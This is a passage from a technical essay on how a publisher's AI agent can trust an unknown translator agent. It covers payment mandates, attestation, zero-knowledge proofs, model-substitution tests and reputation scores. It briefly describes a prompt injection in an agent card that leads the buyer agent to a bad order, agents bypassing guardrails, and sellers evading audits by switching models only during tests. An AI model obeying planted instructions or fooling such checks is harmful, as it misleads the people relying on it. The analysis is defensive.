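3. An employee reads the order there and approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint. The surface then produces two signed mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the publisher is buying, and the Payment Mandate covers the payee, the sum and the card or account.
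4. P sends the Payment Mandate to a credential provider, such as the publisher's digital wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token for this order.
5. P sends the payment token and the Checkout Mandate to T. T checks that the order is the one it signed, and its payment processor checks that the token fits the order.

Both mandates contain the same hash of T's signed order, so nobody can use the payment for a different order. T sees what the publisher is buying but doesn't need the publisher's card number. The wallet sees the payee and the sum but not the contents of the order.

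If nobody will be present, the employee approves "open" mandates in advance, which contain P's public key and a set of limits. P later finds a seller and itself signs the "closed" mandates for the actual order. T and the wallet then check both signatures and whether the order fits the limits. They see only the relevant limits. AP2's earlier documents used "intent mandate" and "cart mandate" for roughly what are now the open and closed Checkout Mandates.

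AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists limits such as a price range, a total budget, dates, permitted sellers and particular items, but none for a category such as translation. The publisher could name the sellers it accepts, but P is supposed to find one the publisher doesn't know. The publisher could also define a new kind of limit, but a checker must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as unmet. T can then return an error so that the publisher can approve the order directly.

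What a mandate proves depends on who signed it. In one version, an outside issuer such as a bank gives the user a credential and vouches that the surface asks for consent before it signs. In the other, the company that supplies the agent signs with its own key, so T has only that company's word that the publisher approved anything and has to decide which such companies to believe. In both versions the mandate concerns the purchase and is no evidence that T will translate well or keep the manuscript secret.

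AP2 also does not currently cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it has no standard form for a chain in which P passes its authority on. There is also little experience of the protocol in use. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment of version 0.2 when they analysed its security in *Beyond the Mandate*, so they had to build their own.

### Card networks and the FIDO Alliance

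Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google so that users can authorise and control what agents do for them. It is compatible with AP2. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes it as proof of what the user authorised, which helps to settle a dispute afterwards but doesn't prevent a bad purchase.

Visa relies on the payment account to verify AI agents. In November, Visa launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). A payment credential can link an agent to an account, but without a record like Mastercard's it doesn't show what the account holder asked the agent to buy.

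EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, is working on a way to track what an agent has already spent. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a shopper who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. A fourth purchase could take the total over $300 even though the card credential is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. In a draft published on 1 September, EMVCo (2026) proposed "Intent Services", a shared layer where the parties to a payment can register what the consumer authorised and look up its current state. A bank could use this record to catch Q's second $400 request, but more companies could learn what a customer plans to buy. EMVCo took comments until 30 September and may later add ways to identify the agent in a payment.

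The FIDO Alliance is trying to turn several of these ideas into common standards. One of its groups works on how agents authenticate and receive authority from users. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired that group at its launch in April 2026. The alliance's payments group is using AP2 and Verifiable Intent as a starting point. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both as contributions that the group will evaluate and develop further, so they aren't finished FIDO standards. Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International to make their agent protocols compatible, according to *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026).

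If T accepts cards, these schemes could eventually give it good evidence that the publisher approved the payment. They would help P much less, because P's main concern is the file.

### Chains between organisations

The bank could check the chain from the publisher to Q because it already had the publisher's public key. T doesn't have that key, and P doesn't have the key of T's operator. T and P may also lack a shared root of trust, meaning an issuer that both accept.

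Reece divides this problem into two parts. The first is getting a stranger's key, which public infrastructure can handle, for instance through a standard web address where each organisation publishes its keys. The second is confirming that the key belongs to the real organisation, which always requires an initial check. The parties need to do this check only once. If T's operator signs each new key with the old one, the publisher can follow the changes without repeating the check for the next book.

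T may also be unable to read P's authority. Some OAuth tokens are random strings that only the issuing server can interpret, so T would have to ask the publisher's server about each one. Other tokens have readable fields, but two companies may use different fields for the same thing. Suppose a gateway converts the publisher's token into a format with fields for the amount and expiry time but none for the purpose. The converted token would keep the $400 limit but lose the restriction to translation. For actions that need a person's approval, Reece proposes that the parties declare how one format maps onto the other, and that the receiver refuse if the mapping is incomplete or ambiguous.

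Agents can also lose track of the principal when they exchange tokens. OAuth's token exchange can record that one party acts for another, but Reece points out that after several exchanges an outsider can't verify that each agent passed on no more authority than it had, or that the principal stayed the same throughout. T then can't tell whether P is entitled to the translation it requests.

Kasselman and colleagues describe a way to pass authority between organisations using existing standards. P's authorisation server issues a grant addressed to the other organisation's server, and P exchanges the grant there for a token that the second organisation's services accept. This suits companies that already do business together but not strangers such as P and T, because the second server must be set up to accept grants from the first.

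T may not learn in time that authority has been cancelled, just as it may not learn in time that a credential has been revoked. Reece wants receivers to decide from stored information instead of contacting the publisher's server about every request, and to refuse a request when that information is too old.

Reece concludes that no widely deployed mechanism meets all these needs. The draft is one consultant's list of requirements, without a design that meets them, and the IETF hasn't endorsed it. Still, AP2's designers chose to leave out delegation between agents, which suggests that they hadn't settled the matter either.

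### Valid orders that nobody wanted

An order can pass all these checks even if the publisher never wanted it. Suppose a line in M's agent card persuades P that M is the publisher's preferred translator. P orders a translation from M for $400 before midnight. P's signature is genuine and the order fits the limits, so the bank pays. P can also place an unwanted order without an attacker's involvement, for example if the publisher wants a translation for readers in Brazil and P orders one for Portugal.

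The signatures prove that P approved the order and that the publisher had given P authority for orders like it, but not that the publisher wanted this particular order. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the mandates in an early version of AP2 protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning that led to it. Aviv and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about version 0.2. They catalogued 48 threats and demonstrated attacks that covered the eight they rated most serious. Because they used their own test system, their results show that such attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed against a commercial service.

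AP2's designers accept much of this. They assume in their documentation that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and they treat every agent as a possible attacker. They rely on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage. Louck and colleagues found that this protection depends on somebody filling in the limits, and they propose asking the user about any spending the user hasn't approved.

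Limits on spending also don't reduce the $20,000 loss if M leaks the manuscript.

The publisher could narrow P's authority by listing the translators it may use. The bank would then refuse to pay M. But T isn't on the list either, so P would have to turn down the $400 offer and the publisher would pay $900. To exclude every unwanted order, the publisher would have to decide in advance exactly what it wanted and from whom, which is the work it meant to give P. A looser rule, such as requiring the seller to hold a translators' association credential, would keep some of the saving and some of the risk.

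Narrowing P's authority works only if P has no other way to act. Reece gives the example of an agent that also has its principal's login or a saved session. If P can use the publisher's stored card, it can ignore the chain.

The publisher could instead confirm each purchase. Kasselman and colleagues warn that a click on "yes" in the agent's own window doesn't count as authorisation. The authorisation server has to obtain the approval, for example through a notification on the employee's phone, and issue a grant that reflects it. They also say the existing protocol for such notifications is poorly suited to approvals that an agent needs halfway through a task. Reece would limit each approval to one exact action and a single use, and would forbid agents further down the chain to drop the approval requirement. But Reece notes that the record shows only what content the approval covered, not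 what the person understood. An employee who sees "M, translation, $400" may approve it because nothing looks wrong.

Confirmation also takes a few minutes of an employee's time, which is worth spending to protect a $20,000 secret but not to approve the payments of less than ten cents that make up most of the x402 traffic on Base. If the employee earns $30 an hour, one minute costs 50 cents, at least five times the payment. People who receive dozens of requests a day may also stop reading them. Asking only about purchases above a set budget reduces the number of requests, but lets through any unwanted order that fits the budget. The publisher would do better to let P spend small sums freely and require a person's approval before the manuscript leaves its server.

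## Checking what software an agent runs and what it did

Before an employee lets the manuscript leave the publisher's server, P needs to know what T will do with it. P can't learn this from T's name, credentials or authority. T's card may list a top model for the translation and a policy of deleting every file afterwards, while T's operator runs a cheap model and keeps a copy of everything.

A seller can profit by answering some requests with a cheaper model while billing for the advertised one, and buyers can't detect the swap from any single answer. They often take the seller's word for which model they are using. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", third-party services that resell access to AI models with little information about who runs them. Their addresses appear in 187 research papers, so even researchers, who have good reason to care which model they use,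 relied on sellers they could hardly check.

Most of the methods below were built to deal with swapped models, which could cost the publisher some or all of the $400 fee. A copied manuscript could cost it much more, at $20,000.

### Remote attestation

Attestation is signed evidence, usually from hardware, of which software is running on a machine. It relies on an enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. Intel's SGX protects single programs this way, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. If T ran in an enclave, the check would go roughly as Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe it:

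1. T's operator loads the program into the enclave. The hardware computes a hash of the code, called the measurement.
2. P sends a fresh random number, as in authentication.
3. The hardware produces a statement that contains the measurement, P's number and any data the program adds, such as a hash of its input and output. It signs the statement with a key that T's operator should not be able to reach.
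4. P checks the signature, following certificates back to the chip maker or cloud company.
5. P compares the measurement with a published value. If the source code is public, P's software can build the program and compute the value itself.

The program can also generate a key pair inside the enclave and put the public key in the signed statement. P then encrypts the manuscript with that key, so only the attested program can decrypt it. If the program's code returns the translation to P and sends nothing elsewhere, T's operator never sees the text. This protects the publisher against the $20,000 loss, which no signature or credential could do.

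Jin and colleagues tested attestation as a way to check that an agent runs behind a guardrail, which is software that screens the agent's messages and actions. Developers often say their agent does, but customers can't otherwise tell. The researchers put a public guardrail and an agent in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. They then changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 tests, a byte of the signed statement in 100 and the agent's reply in another 100, and the check caught every change. The enclave made the work about 34 per cent slower on average. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of 1.04 cents, but a full day would still cost less than $5, which is small compared with the price of a $400 translation.

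The agent in this test sent all its model calls to outside companies. If T works that way, attestation shows that T's program passed the manuscript to a particular company's service, but not what happened to it there. T's operator could avoid this by running the model inside the protected area too. Large models need graphics processors, and Nvidia sells some with a protected mode. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

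T's operator may also refuse to publish its code. P would then learn that a program with a certain hash ran, but not what the program does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a remedy in which an auditor inspects the code privately and ties its findings to the hash. P can then match the hash in T's attestation to the audit, but has to trust the auditor. Jin and colleagues left the developer's agent private and measured only the guardrail and the code around it. They warn that an agent able to run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail, and suggest that developers load only text prompts into the enclave.

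A public program with a known security hole will still match its published measurement, so P needs an up-to-date list of acceptable versions. The measurement also covers only what the operator loaded at the start, so it stays the same if T later reads a web page with a planted instruction and obeys it.

### Physical attacks on enclaves

Attestation depends on the hardware keeping its signing key secret from the machine's owner. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat this protection on common server chips. All three use a small device placed between the processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, using a device that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which works on an older type of memory, and then extended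 it to current memory in TEE.fail.

The weakness is that server enclaves always encrypt the same data in the same place to the same text, so someone who watches the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and eventually work out secret keys. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract a key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With such a key, they could sign false attestations for software running without any protection. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own.

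T's operator could therefore read the manuscript and still send P a valid attestation if it owns the server. The equipment would cost less than a fifth of what the operator would earn from one leak, and the operator could reuse it on the next customer.

The chip makers don't regard this as a fault in their products. Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption was never meant to stop someone with physical access, and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public list of security flaws. Intel kept to that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice about the later attack. AMD plans no fix either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Nvidia told Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, that physical controls reduce the risk. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fuller protection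 would make the chips significantly more expensive to run. HD Moore, a security specialist, was surprised that the makers could exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". The makers' position is reasonable for a company that rents a machine in a guarded data centre and worries about hackers, but it doesn't help P, which wants protection from whoever owns the machine.

Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the memory encryption in current chips, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Users have instead started to check where the hardware is. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual looked at how blockchain networks that use enclaves reacted. Every network that published a response either already restricted who could run its machines or began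 to do so.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a standard signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company. P could then refuse any enclave on hardware that T's operator owns. The proposal is still a draft and has no built-in way to revoke a statement, though statements made with Intel's software expire after five years, or sooner if the issuer chooses.

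With such a check, P would be relying on the cloud company and its staff. They could carry out the same attacks, and a government could order them to. Other attacks need no extra hardware. One paper describes how a malicious cloud host could infer secrets by watching how protected programs use shared parts of the processor. In its response, *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says that programmers can prevent this by writing their software carefully. Still, a large cloud company has far more to lose than the $5,000 that this manuscript would fetch, so moving the enclave from T's operator to the cloud company removes most of the danger.

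### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. It could show which model T used, and P would not have to trust any hardware. T's operator first publishes a commitment, *c*, a short value that fixes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without revealing them. T then proves this statement about the input *x* and output *y*:

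*There are weights W such that commit(W) = c, and running the model with W on x gives y.*

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and *NanoZK* (2026) describes a method that proves each one separately:

1. T runs the model and records a hash of the numbers that pass from each layer to the next.
2. For each layer, T creates a proof that the layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights. Several machines can work on different layers at once.
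3. P checks every proof, and checks that each layer started from the previous layer's output.
4. P compares *c* with the commitment for the model that T advertised. Without this comparison, T could give a perfect proof for the cheap model.

Creating a proof takes much longer than checking one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested zkLLM, a proof system, on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. zkLLM took 388 seconds to create a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. A model normally runs once for each token, or word fragment, that it writes. *DiFR* (2025) puts proving at 803 seconds per run for a 13-billion-weight model, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. Preparing the commitments would take another 23 days.

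Those totals assume a separate proof for every token. But a model can process a long stretch of finished text in one run, which a single proof could cover. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proving how a developer trained a model, reports taking 131 seconds to prove one run over 512 tokens with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a book of 250,000 tokens, counting the original and the translation, would take about 18 hours. This estimate is rough because T would also have to prove how it chose each token, and splitting the book into short stretches would leave the model with less context. Many current models are also far larger.

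*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a check that takes less computation. T commits to all the intermediate numbers of a run, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along one path through the network. P can check them in 12 milliseconds, but P examines only a small part of the calculation, so T has some chance of cheating undetected.

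The proof hides T's weights from P, but T can still read the manuscript, so the term "zero-knowledge" could mislead the publisher. T's operator could sell the book and still give a valid proof of which model translated it.

### Running the job again

P could instead pay other agents to repeat T's work and compare the results. ERC-8004 includes a registry for recording such checks, and in some designs the checkers put up a stake. This method suits calculations with one right answer, but two honest runs of a language model can produce different translations, because models usually choose among likely words partly at random and different chips and software round numbers differently. A checker can allow for this by running T's finished text through the advertised model to see whether each word was a plausible choice. It then has to decide how much deviation to accept, since a strict limit will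 lead it to accuse honest agents and a loose one will let a similar but cheaper model pass.

A full check requires at least one more run of the model, so P might have only some chapters checked. Suppose T used a cheap model for 3 of 30 chapters. A checker that examines 5 chapters at random has a 43 per cent chance of including at least one of the three, and one that examines 10 has a 72 per cent chance.

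A bigger problem is that every checker has to see the text. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that, in general, adding operators makes a result more reliable but a secret less safe. If T and each of three checkers had a 2 per cent chance of leaking the whole manuscript, the chance of a leak would rise from 2 to almost 8 per cent. That would add about $1,150 to the publisher's expected loss, more than twice what the publisher saves by choosing T. P could reasonably use this method for a press release, but not for a confidential book.

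### Statistical tests for a substituted model

P can also check T's answers for signs of a substitute model. One way is to run the advertised model separately and test whether its answers differ from T's. A seller can defeat this test by substituting only some of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined a test of this kind with its false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent. When the seller substituted a fifth of the answers, the test raised the alarm only about 5 per cent of the time, roughly the same rate as for an honest seller. Differences in the software that honest sellers use to run a model could also make the test give wrong results.

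*API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a test for both problems. The tester runs each answer through the advertised model and measures how surprising the words are compared with what that model would typically write. An honest seller's settings tend to shift all the scores in a batch together, so the tester first corrects for that shift. A substitute model still leaves some answers with unusually high scores. The tester counts the answers more than three standard deviations above the expected score and flags the seller if there are more than honest settings would explain.

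With 200 requests to each seller, the test falsely accused each of 26 honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a substitute model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test caught the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of advertised model, substitute and type of request. Two older tests, recalibrated to allow for the same range of honest settings, caught none of these substitutions in the comparisons with short answers. The new test was less reliable against one substitute, an earlier release of the advertised model running on its developer's own platform. When that model wrote a quarter of the answers, the test detected it 78 per cent of the time with short answers and fixed settings, but only 7 per cent of the time with longer answers and the seller's default settings, which is how ordinary customers use a service.

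An alarm alone does not prove cheating. If 100 of 1,000 sellers cheat, then at the 69 per cent detection rate and the worst false-alarm rate, the test would flag 69 cheats and about 62 honest sellers, so only slightly more than half of the flagged sellers would be cheats. Repeating the test with new requests would help.

The test costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. But the tester needs the advertised model's weights, which rules out models whose developers keep them secret. P would also have to send T about 200 small jobs, and T's own instructions to its model could affect the answers. If T's operator recognises the test, it can use the advertised model until the test is over. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends test questions that look like ordinary traffic. Even if the operator doesn't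 cheat, a pass applies only to the period of the test.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it can show about T | Cost | Delay | Whom P must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Which program ran in the enclave, and that only this program could decrypt the manuscript | A few dollars a day for a small machine, more for one that can run a large model | About a third more running time | The chip maker, whoever controls the machine, whoever reviewed the code, and any outside model company |
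| Zero-knowledge proof | That a particular model produced this text from this input | Heavy computing for T | Minutes for each run of a mid-sized model, hours or more for a book | Whoever linked the published commitment to the model's name |
| Re-execution | That the advertised model could plausibly have produced the text | At least one extra run for each full check | About as long as the extra run | The checkers, including with the manuscript |
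| Statistical test | That a batch of answers fits the advertised model, within known error rates | Less than 16 cents in fees | Minutes, plus the time for 200 requests | T's operator not to change models after the test |

Only attestation offers any protection against copying. If T's program runs an open model outside the enclave, P could combine attestation with a statistical test, but P would again have to worry about who can read the text there.

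### Integrity and good conduct

These methods can verify integrity, meaning that a certain program or model ran without alteration, but the program may still be harmful. Suppose T's published code contains a line that sends each manuscript to the operator. The measurement would still match, and a zero-knowledge proof of the translation would still be valid, because the program ran exactly as written.

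Few thieves would publish such a line, but they could hide the same effect in a subtle flaw. Jin and colleagues therefore insist that nobody should advertise their system, which proves that a guardrail ran, as proof of safety. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can study it and find a way past. Guardrails also make mistakes. In the team's tests, a content guardrail called Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 per cent of unsafe material, and 41 per cent of its warnings were false.

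One reply is to prove directly that the program followed a rule about its conduct. The publisher doesn't need to know everything T's program does if it has evidence that the manuscript never left the enclave. The system in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) takes this approach for agents on supercomputers, attesting whether an agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from the job it was authorised to do. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), the user sends a policy with the request and receives a signed statement covering the model, the data, the agent's policy, the user's policy, the input and the result.

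The reply works for rules about things a computer can observe. P could require that T's program connect only to the publisher's server, use a model with a particular hash, and erase its decryption key after delivery. It is safer for rules to list what is allowed than what is forbidden. If the publisher only forbids T to email the manuscript, T could still upload it to a website or write passages into an error log that its operator reads.

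A rule about meaning is harder to enforce. Suppose T may search the web for unfamiliar terms but must not reveal the book's contents. A program can block searches that repeat a long passage word for word, but it can't reliably recognise a paraphrase of the plot. The publisher could forbid all searches, but the translation would be somewhat worse. There is no exact test for rules like "keep the author's humour" or "act in the publisher's interest". T could have a second model judge its work and prove that this model ran, but the model's judgement may still be wrong.

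In the manuscript case, secrecy is therefore easier to prove than quality, while T's record is better evidence of quality than of secrecy. P could rely on the record for quality and on attestation for secrecy, provided that T's code gives the manuscript no other way out, the model runs inside the enclave, and a cloud company that P trusts owns the machine. If T's operator can't offer all of this, P can judge both quality and secrecy only by T's past conduct.

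## Working out a score from an agent's past dealings

P can't inspect a translation that T hasn't written yet, or prove in advance that it will arrive on time. Online shoppers have a similar problem. Tadelis notes in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* that a customer in a shop can touch the goods, while strangers on a platform may be thousands of miles apart and unable to check who the other person is. eBay has therefore collected users' opinions of one another since 1996, and registries such as ERC-8004's now collect opinions of agents. P still has to use those opinions to estimate how T will do the next job.

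### The beta formula

The simplest estimate is the percentage of good jobs. But this makes 19 good jobs out of 20 look the same as 190 out of 200, and gives a perfect score to an agent that has done two jobs well. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score that also depends on the number of reports:

*score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)*

The formula comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible success rate is, given the reports so far. Before any reports arrive, the method treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, so an unknown agent scores 0.5. Good reports shift the curve towards higher rates and bad ones shift it towards lower rates, and it usually narrows as reports accumulate. The score is the curve's average, which is the estimated chance that the next job will go well. For T, the score is 20/22,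 or 0.909.

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), a trust model for software agents, uses the same formula and adds a measure of confidence, which is the probability that the agent's true success rate is within a chosen distance of its score. The table uses a distance of 0.05.

| Agent | Good | Bad | Percentage good | Beta score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 19 | 1 | 95 | 0.909 | 61% |
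| A rival | 190 | 10 | 95 | 0.946 | Over 99% |
| A newcomer | 2 | 0 | 100 | 0.75 | 17% |

T and the rival have the same percentage, but P has much better evidence about the rival. The newcomer scores lowest despite its perfect record because an agent that does only half its jobs well would do both of its first two jobs well a quarter of the time.

T's one bad report was for lateness, but the translation itself may have been excellent. Jøsang and Ismail let a customer split a report, so this job could count as half good and half bad, which would raise T's score to 0.932. They also let reports on valuable jobs count for more, so that a seller can't earn a high score from many trivial jobs.

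A single score still mixes different qualities. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a separate record for each type of task, in which recent and strictly checked jobs count for more. In their example, one agent has done 500 debugging jobs, 92 per cent of them successful according to automated tests. Another has done only 50, but also 30 security audits, with an 85 per cent success rate according to expert reviewers. A single score would probably rank the first agent higher for a security audit, while separate records would rank the second higher. Chishti and colleagues haven't tested the design, and they acknowledge that nobody has a standard way to measure how strict a check was.

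P could similarly keep separate scores for T's quality, punctuality and discretion. Customers can't see leaks, so P shouldn't count the 20 jobs without a known leak as 20 successes for discretion, which would give a score of 0.955. With no observations to enter, the formula gives 0.5, the same as for an agent P has never heard of. This doesn't mean that T leaks half its files, and P has to estimate the risk of leaks in another way.

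### Forgetting old dealings

An agent's early jobs may be a poor guide to how it works now. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1. P multiplies its running totals of good and bad reports by this factor before adding each new report. With a factor of 0.95, the latest job counts as 1, the one before as 0.95, the one before that as 0.9025, and so on. These weights never add up to more than 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, however long the record is. Even an endless run of good jobs therefore can't raise the agent's score above 21/22, or about 0.955.

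The order of the jobs now matters. T's score is 0.907 if the late job was its first and 0.865 if it was its latest. The rival's score drops to about 0.91 if its bad jobs were spread evenly, because P has discarded most of the evidence that distinguished the rival from T.

In return, P notices a decline sooner. Suppose an agent does 200 good jobs and then only bad ones. Its score falls below 0.5 at the 201st bad job without forgetting, but at the 14th with a forgetting factor of 0.95. That is still far too slow for a publisher that could lose $20,000 on one job.

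This method measures age in jobs, so an agent that has been idle for a year keeps its score. A cut-off by date avoids that. For example, eBay's detailed seller ratings, introduced in 2007, dropped reports after 12 months. P needs to know the age of the evidence as well as the age of the score. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), a draft for a proposed agent protocol, recommends that buyers rely only on scores calculated within the past 30 seconds, but a score that recent can still rest on reviews from last year.

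### EigenTrust

The beta formula can give every reviewer equal weight, though some deserve more than others. EigenTrust weights each agent's opinions by that agent's own score. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for file-sharing networks. Their paper, *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, assumes that users who supply genuine files also tend to give honest ratings.

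Each agent first subtracts its bad dealings with another agent from its good ones, and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides the results by their total, so that its ratings of everyone add up to 1. This stops an agent from gaining influence by handing out enormous ratings. The score *t* of agent *j* is then:

*t(j) = (1 − a) × [c(1, j) × t(1) + … + c(n, j) × t(n)] + a × p(j)*

Here *c(i, j)* is the share of agent *i*'s ratings that goes to *j*. The restart weight, *a*, is the fraction of the total score set aside for agents the designers trusted from the beginning, and *p(j)* is *j*'s share of that fraction.

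Take three agents, A, B and C. A rates only B, B splits its ratings evenly between A and C, and C rates only A. A is the only pre-trusted agent, and the restart weight is 0.2. The equations are:

- *t(A) = 0.8 × [0.5 × t(B) + t(C)] + 0.2*
- *t(B) = 0.8 × t(A)*
- *t(C) = 0.8 × 0.5 × t(B)*

Substituting the last two equations into the first gives *t(A) = 0.576 × t(A) + 0.2*, so A scores 0.472, B 0.377 and C 0.151. In a larger network, a computer starts with the pre-trusted agents' shares and recalculates everyone's score until the scores barely change. This took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 users.

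Each agent's score can be understood as the share of time an imaginary customer spends with it while moving from agent to agent by following recommendations. At each step, the customer has a 20 per cent chance of going back to A instead.

The choice of pre-trusted agents greatly affects the scores. If C were pre-trusted instead of A, C's score would rise from 0.151 to 0.321 with the same ratings. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few pre-trusted agents, for example the network's designers. On the open agentic web, someone would have to choose them on behalf of strangers who may not accept the choice.

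In simulations where up to 70 per cent of users independently supplied bad files, EigenTrust cut bad downloads to around 10 per cent, most of them due to honest users' mistakes. The simulated users could tell when they had received a bad file, but a leak is much harder to notice. Kamvar and colleagues also tested groups of cheats that praised one another, a problem that gets worse when one party can create many Sybil identities.

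### What a personal score keeps

EigenTrust gives everyone the same score for an agent. An agent could instead ask only the agents it has dealt with, or also ask the agents that those have dealt with, and get an answer that depends on its own connections. If it keeps extending its questions to more distant agents, its answer eventually becomes the same as everyone else's. This global score is convenient for a newcomer like P but leaves out several things P would want to know.

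An EigenTrust score doesn't show how likely an agent is to do a good job, so B's 0.377 doesn't mean that B succeeds 38 per cent of the time. The scores of all agents add up to 1, so the average in a network of 1,000 is only 0.001, and two agents with equal scores might both be excellent or both mediocre. Because EigenTrust replaces negative ratings with zero, it also treats an agent that cheated a customer like one the customer never dealt with. Newcomers score zero too. To give them a chance, Kamvar and colleagues send 10 per cent of downloads to users with a score of zero. That risk is reasonable when someone is downloading a song, but too great when the job involves an unpublished book.

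A global score also leaves out who gave the ratings and whether those customers wanted what P wants. A trust graph, which records who has dealt with whom and how it went, keeps this information. P might find a report from a publisher it has worked with for years, which once hired T to translate a novel, and give it more weight than ten reports from people who needed menus translated.

TRAVOS does this with numbers. P starts with its own dealings with T and asks others only if its confidence is too low. It then checks how accurate each adviser has been. Suppose an adviser reports T's 19 good jobs and one bad, a score of 0.909. P looks up earlier cases in which this adviser gave an agent a score between 0.8 and 1 and P then dealt with that agent. From those dealings P calculates the probability that the true success rate for such recommendations really was between 0.8 and 1. It moves the adviser's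 score towards 0.5 according to the result:

| P's dealings after similar advice | Probability that the advice is accurate | Adviser's 0.909 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 good, 0 bad | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 4 good, 4 bad | 0.02 | 0.51 |

P also gives less weight to the number of jobs that an unreliable adviser reports, so the adviser can't win by claiming thousands.

Teacy and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with 20 advisers. When half the advisers lied, TRAVOS estimated sellers' success rates at least as accurately as a version of the beta system that discards unusual opinions, and its estimates improved as it learnt which advisers were reliable. When all 20 lied, both methods were less accurate than assuming a success rate of 0.5 for every seller.

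TRAVOS suits an agent that deals repeatedly with the same advisers. A publisher that commissions three translations a year would need almost three years to collect eight outcomes, even if one adviser gave all the advice. The method also assumes that T treats all its customers alike, whereas T's operator might handle a restaurant's menu carefully but sell a valuable manuscript.

P could buy a score from a specialist instead. Hood's draft proposes that credit bureaus rate agents, each using its own formula, so two bureaus could give T different scores for good reasons. P would need to know how each bureau calculates its scores before it could compare a 0.8 from one with a 0.8 from another.

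### Why honest reports are scarce

All these calculations depend on customers reporting what happened. Writing a review takes work and mostly helps other people. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) studied how this affected eBay, using about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other in public.

About 70 per cent of traders left a rating. If buyers and sellers had decided independently, both would have done so in 49 per cent of transactions, but both did in 64 per cent. Sellers left a rating 87.4 per cent of the time after the buyer had rated them, and 51.4 per cent of the time when the buyer hadn't. Many sellers were waiting to see what the buyer wrote, and a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. Two-thirds of users had a perfect score. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by two other researchers that buyers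 were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21 per cent of transactions, so much of the dissatisfaction went unrecorded.

In 2007 eBay added detailed ratings of sellers that only buyers could give. Sellers saw only averages and couldn't tell who had given which rating. Sellers retaliated with a negative rating 46.8 per cent of the time when a buyer complained in public, but only 0.4 per cent of the time when a buyer gave the lowest detailed rating and a positive public one. In a laboratory market, a public score of 10 meant about a 50 per cent chance of high quality under the old rules, and about 80 per cent when participants could also give detailed ratings like eBay's. Saeedi found that the overall quality of eBay's marketplace improved after eBay changed its rules on retaliation.

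But people also leave ratings because they hope to get a good one in return. A small survey of sellers on Amazon's German site, where only buyers gave ratings, suggested that about 41 per cent of transactions were rated. In a registry for agents, hiding or delaying ratings likewise makes complaints safer but may lead to fewer ratings.

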